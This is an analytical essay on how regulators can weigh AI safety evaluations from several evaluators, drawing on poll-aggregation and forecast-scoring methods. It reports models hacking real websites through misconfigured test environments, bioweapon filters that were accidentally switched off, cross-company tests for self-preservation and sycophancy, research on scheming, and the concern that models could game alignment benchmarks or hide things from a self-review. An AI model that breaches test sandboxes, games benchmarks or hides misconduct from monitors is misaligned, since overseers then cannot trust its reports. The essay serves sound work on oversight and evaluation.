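| Average of all four | −8 | −4 | +2 | +10 | 20, 40, 60 |
| University | −10 | −6 | 0 | +8 | 22, 42, 62 |
| Advocacy group | −18 | −14 | −8 | 0 | 30, 50, 70 |

All three rows fit the scores perfectly, so the scores can't show which anchor is right. More tests by the same evaluators would measure the differences more precisely but still wouldn't identify the right anchor. The choice matters a great deal to a regulator whose rule applies above a fixed threshold, because model B could be at 40%, 42% or 50%.

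The average depends on which evaluators happen to publish, so it is less neutral than it seems. If a second advocacy group reports the same scores as the first, the averages rise to 22, 42 and 62. The company's house effect then goes from −8 to −10, although neither the company nor the models have changed. A company could lower the average by hiring more contractors.

Silver Bulletin deals with part of this problem by leaving sponsored polls out of its reference average. The same rule here would exclude the company, the contractor it pays and probably the advocacy group, leaving the university as the reference. This is defensible when the university also publishes its methods, but weak elicitation by the university would make every level too low.

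For dangerous capabilities, a regulator can sometimes do better by checking the evaluators' logs. If the advocacy group's logs show real successes, then the true levels are at least 30%, 50% and 70%, and the other three evaluators must have failed to elicit the models' full capabilities. If the logs show that the group counted half-finished tasks as successes, its scores are too high and the regulator can't use it as the anchor. Reading a random sample of logs takes far less work than repeating the whole evaluation.

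An institute could also train a model to have a particular hidden ability, give it to each evaluator without saying what the ability is, and see how much of it each one finds. Because the institute knows the right answer, this would measure skill at elicitation directly. It would be weaker evidence of how an evaluator behaves when the result matters to its funder, since no contract would depend on the test.

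Neither approach works for estimates of the probability of a catastrophe. For these, house effects can show that one evaluator's estimates are usually five times higher than another's, but not which evaluator is closer to the true probability.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out that a constant bias cancels out when someone tracks a change over time, so measuring the change doesn't require an anchor. All four evaluators in the table agree that each model completed 20 percentage points more of the tasks than the one before. A regulator who wanted only the rate of progress could use the company's figures uncorrected, as long as the company's bias had stayed the same.

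### How much of a measured lean to believe

A firm that has published two polls can look biased by chance. Analysts therefore use shrinkage, which pulls an estimate based on few data towards the average, by more when the data are fewer. FiftyPlusOne uses a simple formula:

corrected house effect = measured house effect × *n*/(*n* + 5)

Here *n* is the number of polls by that firm. With three results, the formula keeps 3/8 of the measured effect, so a lean of −8 becomes −3. With 50 results, it keeps more than 90%.

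The constant of 5 suits American election polls, but other data may need a different one. In general, the right constant is the variance of the random error in a single result divided by the variance of the true house effects, where variance is the square of the typical size. If chance moves a single score by about 9 points and evaluators' true leans are typically about 4 points, the constant is 81/16, or about 5. If chance moves scores by only 2 points, the constant is 4/16, and a reader with just three results would keep more than 90% of the measured lean. In the invented table, the gaps are exactly the same for all three models, which suggests very little random error, so a reader could reasonably keep the full −8.

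An analyst can also shrink an evaluator's estimated lean towards a value other than zero. Silver Bulletin, for example, initially assumes that a partisan poll leans 1.7 points in its sponsor's favour. For a company testing its own model, the medical evidence on funding supports starting with some assumed lean in the company's favour, then gradually replacing that assumption with the company's own record. An evaluator with no obvious stake can start at zero.

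### What data exist for AI

To estimate house effects, several evaluators have to repeatedly test the same versions of the same models on the same tasks. If chance moves each score by about 6 points, the difference between two evaluators' scores on one model has a typical error of 8.5 points. Narrowing the 95% margin on their average difference to 4 points would take about 17 shared models. By the time two evaluators had tested that many, the early results might be too old to be useful.

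Two evaluators who haven't tested the same model can be compared through a third. If the company and the contractor both tested model A, and the contractor and the university both tested model B, adding the two differences gives the gap between the company and the university. With the same random error of 6 points, this indirect comparison has a typical error of 12 points, compared with 8.5 for a direct one. Evaluators who share no models with anyone else can't be compared with the others.

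In the best-known cross-test, in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for behaviors including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models, but found some "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse.

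A company that praises a rival's models is speaking against its own interest, but the praise may also have a technical cause. A company develops its tests while looking for faults in its own models, so those tests may be better at catching its own models' faults than a rival's. The exercise doesn't yield a house effect for either company, because each mostly used its own tests and the scores had no common scale.

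With a common test, an exchange of this kind would be very informative. Suppose companies X and Y both run the same dangerous tasks on both of their models, with these invented results:

| | X's model | Y's model |
|---|---|---|
| Tested by X | 20% | 30% |
| Tested by Y | 32% | 26% |

Each company rates its own model as less dangerous than the other's, X by 10 points and Y by 6. Any real difference between the models widens one gap and narrows the other by the same amount, so it cancels when the gaps are added. Each company's general tendency to score high or low cancels too. The total, 16 points, is how much the two companies together favour their own models, apart from random error.

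The four numbers don't show how much of the 16 points comes from each company. If each favours its own model by 8, Y's model is really 2 points more dangerous, but if X is responsible for all 16, X's model is 6 points more dangerous. Oostrom's comparisons of rival drug makers had the same problem, though the design here at least measures the total. A third evaluator with no stake in either company could determine each company's share by testing both models.

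In late 2024 the American and British government institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. Their tests were largely complementary, which covered more risks but gave few pairs of scores to compare. An international network of government institutes has since run exercises in which several members test the same models, mainly to learn how differences in method affect results. These exercises are close to what a house-effect model needs, but they would not reveal a lean shared by all the governments or the lean of any company or advocacy group.

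Public benchmarks are probably the largest source of overlapping scores. Companies publish results for their own models, and outsiders such as Epoch AI and Stanford's HELM project run many of the same tests. Test conditions may differ, as they did for o3 on FrontierMath, but once someone has matched the conditions, the paired scores can show how far a company's results for its own models run above independent ones.

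Companies seldom publish careful tests of rivals, so such pairs can't separate favouritism from generous scoring in general. A regulator may not need to separate them, because it has to subtract their combined effect from the company's next score for its own model, provided that the next test resembles the earlier ones. A regulator should not apply a correction learned from coding benchmarks to tests on biological weapons, where the company has the opposite incentive.

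### When a house effect does not stay put

The model assumes that each evaluator's lean is constant, which is only roughly true even in polling, because firms change their methods. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) lets a firm's house effect shift from the date it began including an online sample. FiftyPlusOne gives each past election cycle half the weight of the one after it, and caps the combined weight of past cycles at about a fifth of the estimate.

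A correction can remain in use after the error it was meant to fix has gone. Before 2026, American polls had repeatedly underestimated Republicans, and many firms adjusted their samples by party or past vote to compensate. Neal Rothschild reports that the 2026 results raised the question of whether these adjustments had helped cause the new error. If an analyst had relied on the earlier record and taken another 3 points off the Democrats' 9-point lead in the House polls, the error would have grown from 5 points to 8.

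AI evaluators probably change their methods more often than pollsters do, since each new model calls for new tools and harder tasks. Suppose the company in the example improves its elicitation, so that its house effect around the average goes from −8 to 0. If it then correctly reports 50% for a new model, a reader who still adds 8 points will get 58% and penalise the company for improving. The company might also report even lower results if it expects a regulator to add 8 points to them.

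House effects also vary with the subject. In the New Zealand model, one firm overestimated the Green vote by about four points, but it needn't have the same lean for other parties. In Jackman's study, Newspoll's figures were 2.9 points too low for the Coalition's share against Labor but only 1.4 too low for its share of first-choice votes, an error small enough that it could have been chance. The difference was partly due to how firms worked out the second choices of people who backed minor parties.

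FiftyPlusOne treats house effects as mostly a property of the firm, so it discounts differences between races. After *n* polls of a race, it keeps only *n*/(*n* + 20) of a firm's extra lean in that race, or 13% after three polls. Discounting this heavily may be a mistake for AI, because a company's incentives differ between risk areas and an evaluator may employ excellent hackers but no biologists. It makes sense to estimate a separate house effect for each risk area when there are enough results, and to shrink it towards the evaluator's overall lean when there are not.

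An evaluator's lean may also depend on whose model it is testing. The companies in the X and Y example score their rival's model more harshly than their own, and a government institute could do the same with foreign models. Its average lean over all the models would then be wrong for both groups. If a national institute ran 10 points high on foreign models and 2 points low on domestic ones, its house effect over equal numbers of each would be +4. Subtracting 4 would leave the foreign models' scores 6 points too high and the domestic models' scores 6 points too low.

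Measuring bias in percentage points also causes problems near 0% and 100%. A company that runs 8 points low can't report −3% for a model whose level is 5%. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues avoid this by measuring shared bias in the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper or lower limit. If the company turns 40% into 32%, it multiplies the odds by about 0.7. The same factor turns 5% into 3.6%, a drop of only 1.4 points. Fixed corrections in points are safest in the middle of the scale, but correcting the odds is usually better for very weak or very capable models.

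The simplest protection against all these changes is to keep testing the correction on new models. In the invented table, the company's scores are always 10 points below the university's. If both test a new model and the company's score is only 2 points lower, the smaller gap could be due to chance or to a change in either one's methods. A regulator should ask both what they did differently before applying the old correction again.

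## Scoring evaluators on how their past claims turned out

House effects show how much evaluators differ. To find out which of them tends to be right, a regulator needs claims that later events have proved right or wrong, and most published evaluations contain few such claims.

A claim can be scored if it has a probability, a date and a way of settling it agreed in advance. "The next model is unlikely to give serious help with biological weapons" has none of these. A version that could be scored is "There is a 10% chance that beginners using the next model will beat beginners using a search engine in an uplift study published by 30 June." The probability matters as much as the date. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, grades its own predictions, and by 2026 it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate would be excellent for long shots and poor for near-certainties,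 so nobody can judge it without knowing how confident the forecasters were.

### What can stand in for the truth

For most claims about AI, the scorekeeper has to accept a substitute.

Replication works best for measurements. If a second evaluator repeats a test on the same version of the model and gets a similar score, the first score was probably sound, unless both made the same mistake. Later tests with stronger elicitation can refute a claim that a model is unable to do something, but they can't confirm it. A track record based on such tests will therefore reveal underestimates of a model's abilities more often than overestimates. Overestimates are found mainly when someone rereads the logs and finds cheating or lenient marking.

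Incidents can settle claims about safeguards, but only if someone notices and reports them. Evaluators sometimes correct their past claims, which is useful evidence because they know their work best.

Any of these substitutes can change after the forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress against events. The scenario included an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up researchers in early 2025. METR then published a study suggesting that AI tools slowed programmers down, and the AI Futures Project now thinks its estimate was too high for early 2025 and about right for the end of the year.

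The company under evaluation may even control the substitute. At the end of 2024, AI Digest asked forecasters in a survey whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas during 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, OpenAI removed one of those areas, persuasion, from its framework in April, and the question about it was never resolved.

### The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards

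Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 included an unusually frank correction. The company runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that might have revealed the problem. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the outside vendors that vetted the contractors.

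In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a risk rating of "very low", based on an assessment that left out the contractor platforms. The company now says the risk in February was "low".

The February rating holds up when judged by known harm. Anthropic had a model search every message people sent on the platforms during the gap, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the reasoning behind the rating failed, because it left out 50,000 people using models without the filters. That failure is a better guide to the next report than the lack of known harm, and Anthropic says the discovery makes other unknown problems of this kind more likely.

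Mowshowitz points to a similar case. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Two cases are weak evidence about how often Anthropic's ratings are wrong in general, but both count against claims that the company would notice if something went wrong.

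The ratings have no strict definitions, so nobody can say how large the February error was. The August report also raised the rating for harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating and made the change to allow for more uncertainty. A one-step change can therefore reflect either a discovered mistake or only more caution.

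Deducting points for corrections would reward evaluators who never check their work. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, which could mean that the rivals had no such gap or that they have not looked. It is fairer to count the error against the February report and credit the company for disclosing it in August.

### Calibration, Brier score and log score

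Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an evaluator gives 80% to each of fifty events, about forty of them should occur. But a well-calibrated evaluator can still be uninformative. Someone who knows that half of all events of a certain kind happen can say 50% every time and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone predict which ones will happen.

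The Brier score also rewards evaluators for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For each claim, the scorer subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares across all claims. A perfect record scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

The log score is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the evaluator gave to what happened. Lower is better here too, and saying 50% every time scores 0.69. Under either score, evaluators do best on average by stating what they believe. A confident mistake can count for much more under the log score. A single claim adds at most 1 to the Brier total before averaging, but the amount it can add to the log total has no limit. An evaluator who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens has an infinite average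 log score, however well their other claims turn out.

Suppose several evaluators judge the same ten events. They all call the same five likely and the other five unlikely. Four of the likely events happen, and so does one of the unlikely ones. The evaluators differ only in the probabilities they assign.

| Probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
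| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 for everything | 0.25 | 0.69 |

In the second row, each of the eight correct calls adds 0.1², or 0.01, and each of the two wrong ones adds 0.9², or 0.81. The total is 1.70, and dividing by ten gives 0.17. With forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3, the correct calls add more and the wrong ones less, but the total is the same. The evaluator who said 0.8 and 0.2 was perfectly calibrated, but scores only 0.01 better.

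One different outcome would have changed the winner. With nine correct claims, the evaluator who said 0.9 comes first, and with seven, the one who said 0.7 does. Even if every claim has an 80% chance of being correct, exactly eight out of ten will be correct only 30% of the time, so the calibrated evaluator, who said 0.8, would lose about 70% of such contests. It would take about 250 independent claims for the expected gap between the scores of the evaluators who said 0.8 and 0.9 to reach twice its standard error.

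Ten claims can still be enough to reveal gross overconfidence. The evaluator in the top row has a worse log score than someone who assigned 50% to every claim.

Cotra has published a real set of ten forecasts much like this one. In January 2026, she named five tasks she gave AI about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her provisional verdicts from August. AI had completed two of the 80% tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Two more, making a short video and making a simple story game, looked likely to succeed by December. Four of the 20% tasks looked unmet.

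The other two were hard to judge. Cotra could not tell whether an AI agent had yet organised a child's birthday party, since nobody had documented one. She had also given a 20% chance to an AI writing a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI had proved enough new theorems that she considered this prediction beaten "in spirit", but other people told her that the agents could not explain their work well enough to write the paper. If the rest turn out as expected, Cotra's Brier score will be 0.04 if the party counts as a success and the paper does not, and 0.16 if both verdicts are reversed. How these two vague claims are settled would affect her score far more than the difference between a forecast of 0.7 and one of 0.9.

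### Does weighting experts by performance work?

The longest-running test of this comes from a method that Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have since used it on nuclear safety, food poisoning and the volcano on Montserrat. They ask experts two kinds of question. The ones that matter have no known answer. The others, called calibration questions, come from the same field and have answers that the experts don't know but the analyst does or soon will. One asked how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. (The answer was 200.)

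For each question, the experts give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Cooke's method then gives each expert two scores:

- Statistical accuracy measures how probable misses as bad as the expert's would be if the stated ranges were right. In a simplified version, an expert whose 90% ranges miss three answers out of ten gets about 7%, and one who misses five gets about 0.2%.
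- Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can avoid misses by giving enormous ones.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions on the questions that matter.

Such screening can identify many inaccurate experts. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

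Performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of those 33 studies when the same questions both set the weights and tested them, but that test is too easy. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) therefore set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of them.

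Performance weighting improved accuracy only modestly. Averaging the experts' middle estimates produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as those from performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as those from combining the full distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, and performance weighting cut the remaining error by about 11%. It also gave narrower ranges, but they were less statistically accurate on new questions (an average of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights). A regulator who mainly worries about being surprised might reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weights.

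Cooke had an obvious stake in these tests, and others have got less favourable results. Clemen, an early critic, left out one question at a time, set the weights with the others, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and first found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) later reported no significant difference across 40.

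Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that same question. Colson and Cooke also found large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software. The objection about bias is sound, though it doesn't show how large the bias is.

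Cooke and colleagues tested whether the best experts were just lucky by randomly reshuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If luck explained the differences between experts, the shuffled panels would have looked like the real ones, but the real experts differed far more than chance would explain. This shows that some experts were consistently better within one set of questions, but not whether they would still be best five years later or on another subject.

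Cooke's recent panels answered only 7 to 17 calibration questions each. So few questions could still be informative, even though the ten claims revealed little, because his experts differed enormously. In a typical study, the best expert's statistical accuracy was 890,000 times the worst's. A handful of questions can identify someone whose ranges are far too narrow, even if it can't rank two competent people.

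A regulator could apply the method to AI evaluators by asking each to give ranges for quantities that will soon be known, such as a new model's score on a named test or the number of ways around its safeguards that outside testers will find in a month. Hanea and Nane warn in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the method is fairly demanding. Even without calculating weights, the regulator would learn which evaluators' ranges it should widen.

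### Forecasting tournaments and views of catastrophe

Forecasting tournaments score many people on the same questions. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran the best-known one over five years. The winning team picked a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 people based on their results. The superforecasters' success is good evidence that people differ in skill at predicting current events.

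That skill may not help with judging catastrophic risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to make predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some for the next few years and some for 2100. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared people's accuracy on those 38 with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so someone who feared extinction from AI was about as likely to be a good short-term forecaster as someone who dismissed it.

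That result may partly reflect how little the participants differed in skill. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on the short-term questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

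Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual results on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. The largest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. Multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' across the four tests would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones.

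Other AI forecasts have missed in both directions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They were much too low, and too low again the following year. In the AI Digest's survey of 421 people, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%), somewhat too high on a test of programming, and far too low on AI companies' revenue ($16 billion a year, against an actual $30.4 billion). The median forecaster also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological and chemical risk rating to "high", which it did.

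The AI Futures Project found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario it graded had predicted. Forecasts for 2026 then proved too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, and METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. In August, Cotra thought her milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, although she had earlier written on Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high.

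A regulator who raised every forecast of AI progress because of the 2022 results would have made several of the 2025 forecasts less accurate. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

### When a good record misleads

An evaluator can improve its score by predicting things that everybody knows. The calibrated evaluator from the earlier example has a Brier score of 0.16 on ten claims. If it also gives 1% to each of twenty rare events and none of them happens, its score improves to 0.05, although it has shown no new skill. The 2022 tournament had this problem, since many of its questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. Scores are comparable only when evaluators answer the same questions, and it helps to score a simple rule such as "no change" alongside them.

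Vague claims also protect an evaluator's record, because they never count as wrong. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assessed eight major predictions from an essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. After two years, four were still open or too early to grade. A record should therefore show both how many claims an evaluator made and how many could be scored. Otherwise an evaluator who made two precise predictions and missed one will look worse than one who made twenty that nobody can check.

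An evaluator's record is also a weaker guide to its next result if the people who designed its best tests have left. Old results should lose weight over time, as they do in some poll averages, and lose it faster after a change of staff or methods. For small evaluators, it may make more sense to keep records for the lead researchers rather than the organisation.

An evaluator's record also looks worse when companies are good at recognising its serious warnings and fixing the flaws, because the warnings left to score tend to be the weaker ones. Suppose an evaluator issues twenty warnings about flaws. Ten are strong, with an 80% chance of harm if nobody acts, and ten are weak, with a 20% chance. Companies fix the flaws behind nine strong warnings and two weak ones. Of the nine warnings they ignore, eight are weak, and on average 2.4 of the nine lead to harm. The evaluator's apparent success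 rate is 27%, although on average half of its warnings would have come true if companies had ignored them all.

Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by wording their claims carefully. A scorekeeper can test the claim "This flaw lets an outsider read customer data" on the day of the warning, before anyone fixes the flaw. A claim about harm can include the condition "if the company does not fix it by March", and the scorekeeper can cancel the claim if the company fixes the flaw by then.

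However an evaluator's claims are worded, a good record on common events barely tests its judgement about rare catastrophes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, makes a similar point about forecasts of human-level AI, on which experts necessarily have no record. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. As in the earlier example of yearly risks of 1% and 10%, a few years without a catastrophe would do little to settle the disagreement.

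The participants therefore looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. A regulator can ask two evaluators to do the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks its panel about smaller-scale harm from AI as well as catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity. If one evaluator gives a smaller event a 40% chance by 2028, another gives it 5%, and it happens by then, the outcome favours the first by a factor of 8. How far that should shift estimates of catastrophic risk depends on how closely the two risks are linked, so the evaluators should also state their views on that link beforehand.

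## Allowing for shared errors and unpublished results

A regulator who adjusts for each evaluator's bias and track record can still be too confident. The evaluators may all have made the same mistake, and results that would have changed the regulator's conclusion may never have been published.

### How many independent sources there are

How much evidence four agreeing evaluators provide depends on the correlation between their errors, *r*. It is 0 when one evaluator's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 when they all make exactly the same error. If *n* evaluators have errors of the same typical size, and every pair has the same correlation, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent results:

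effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Averaging *n* independent results divides the squared error by *n*. If each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the squared error of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. The *n* evaluators are then equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With four evaluators and a correlation of 0.5, that is 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6.

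| Evaluators | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Most that any number can reach | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Polls of American Senate races belong roughly in the middle column, since shared errors make up about half their squared error. However many firms poll a race, their polls together are worth no more than about two independent polls.

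Ignoring the overlap can make a reader far too confident. In the earlier model of honest and captured sources, an honest evaluator's "safe" verdict had a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Four independent verdicts would have a combined ratio of about 410, which would raise a reader's confidence that the AI model is safe from 50% to 99.8%. If the four count as only 1.6 independent verdicts, the combined ratio is roughly 4.5 to the power of 1.6, or 11, and confidence rises to 92%. This leaves about an 8% chance that the AI model is unsafe, compared with 0.2% if the verdicts were independent.

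A source with different weaknesses adds much more than another of the same kind. Three evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as 1.15 independent evaluators. A fourth like them raises the total to 1.18, while a fully independent one raises it to 2.15 if it gets nearly half of the weight.

Calculating *r* requires knowing the evaluators' errors, and therefore the correct answers, which are rarely known in AI. A reader usually has to guess *r* from what the evaluators share, so it makes sense to try a low and a high value. For four evaluators, correlations of 0.3 and 0.7 give effective numbers of 2.1 and 1.3. If both lead to the same decision, the exact value doesn't matter.

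### What evaluators have in common

The most obvious overlap is in the data. By November 2026, METR, Cotra and several commentators had all concluded that Anthropic's progress had sped up a great deal. But METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews, Cotra relied on METR's report and the company's policy, and the commentators relied mostly on METR too. If Anthropic's internal benchmark scores were wrong, they would all be wrong. Cotra and the commentators could still catch a mistake in METR's reasoning, so their agreement is some evidence that the reasoning is sound.

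METR's reviews differ in how much they rely on information from Anthropic. METR (2026) drew on non-public material from Anthropic for its March review of the company's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, but it also used its own measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from several unreleased tests. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Their agreement with the company therefore adds less evidence about the models, even though they read a fuller version of the report than the public did.

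Evaluators can also share a faulty test. If a benchmark's answers have leaked into a model's training data, everyone who runs the benchmark will overestimate the model's ability. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a similar worry about alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Companies report the scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. If it has, ten evaluators could run the same benchmark and all wrongly conclude that the model behaves well.

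The test environment can also be at fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three already mentioned in which the company's models hacked real systems during testing. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The four cases are therefore little more useful than one as evidence of how often test environments leak. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, which adds more evidence than a fifth case from the same partner would.

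Evaluators also increasingly share a grader, because they use language models to grade answers and search logs. Anthropic first used an AI agent to look for such incidents, but the agent missed a set of transcripts in which the models had also had internet access. Staff found that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding anything else as serious.

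That is a huge sample, but Claude would still miss any kind of misconduct it tends to overlook, however many transcripts it read. Having people or another company's model check a few thousand random transcripts would probably add more than having Claude read another hundred million. The same problem affects a section of Anthropic's August risk report in which Claude reviews the assessment of its own risks. Claude may well spot a gap in the argument, but its review would be least useful if the models were hiding something.

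Shared methods and people can also lead to shared errors. Before OpenAI took on Apollo Research as an embedded evaluator, the two had together tested ways to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the new work builds on that research. This experience should make Apollo Research better at the job, but the two organisations may now share assumptions about what scheming looks like. Shared donors can have a similar effect without putting pressure on anyone, if they mostly fund people who already agree about which dangers matter.

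### Evaluators who adjust towards each other

Some errors become shared only after the measurement. For example, a polling firm whose last poll before an election is far from the others may change how it weights the sample or decide not to publish, which pollsters call herding. This protects the firm from embarrassment and may make its own figure more accurate, but it makes the average of all the polls worse because the average loses some of the firm's independent evidence.

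Suppose four evaluators measure a model independently and publish one after another. Each evaluator after the first reports the midpoint between its own result and the average of the figures already published. In a simple average of the four published figures, the first evaluator's measurement has 55% of the weight instead of 25%, and the last one's has 12.5%. That average is only about as precise as an average of 2.7 independent results. If the first evaluator's measurement were 8 points too low and the others were unbiased, the average would be 4.4 points too low instead of 2.

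The first evaluator of an AI model is usually the company that made it, which often describes its own results to the outsiders it invites. Companies also comment on drafts. After feedback from Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes, including to their methodology, but did not change their conclusions. Because such feedback often fixes real mistakes, a better protection than banning it is for evaluators to record their estimate before they see the company's, and to publish both the original and the revised version, as METR did with its review of the February risk report.

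Herding can make results agree more closely than chance should allow. In polls of 800 people, chance alone typically moves a candidate's share by about 1.8 points. If a dozen such polls typically differed from their average by only 0.6 points, some of the firms must have adjusted their figures or held back odd results. This check is weaker for AI evaluations, since evaluators who run identical tasks on the same model should get similar scores anyway.

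### When silence is bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 why a buyer should be suspicious of a seller who keeps quiet. The same argument applies to an AI company that has tested its model's safety and got a score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. The company can publish the true score or say nothing, but it can't lie. If readers assumed that silent companies were average, at 50, every company with more than 50 would gain by publishing. The silent ones would then average 25, so every company with more than 25 would publish too. This continues until only the companies with the worst scores stay silent, so readers are right to assume the worst about any company that does.

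The argument holds only if readers know that the company has a result, publishing itself has no downside for the company, and everyone agrees on which results are good.

The first condition often fails in AI, because outsiders rarely know which tests a company has run. Let *q* be the probability that it ran the test in question. A company that publishes no score may have a poor one or may not have run the test, and its expected score is 100 × √(1 − *q*)/(1 + √(1 − *q*)).

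| Chance that the company ran the test | Expected score of a silent company |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 75% | 33 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 9 |

If a company is as likely as not to have run the test, its silence is only mildly bad news, because companies that scored below 41 can stay silent and be mistaken for ones that never ran it. A regulator could prevent this by confirming that the test took place, without seeing the result. Even a list of completed tests with no scores would therefore make silence much more informative.

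A real need for secrecy also weakens the inference. Suppose that publishing would give away trade secrets that a company values as much as 20 points on its score. Companies will then publish only scores above 40, and those that stay silent will average 20. If the secrets are worth 50 points or more, nobody publishes, and readers can infer nothing from silence. Silence is therefore stronger evidence of a low score when a company could have published the result without the secret, for example by giving the score but not the method behind it.

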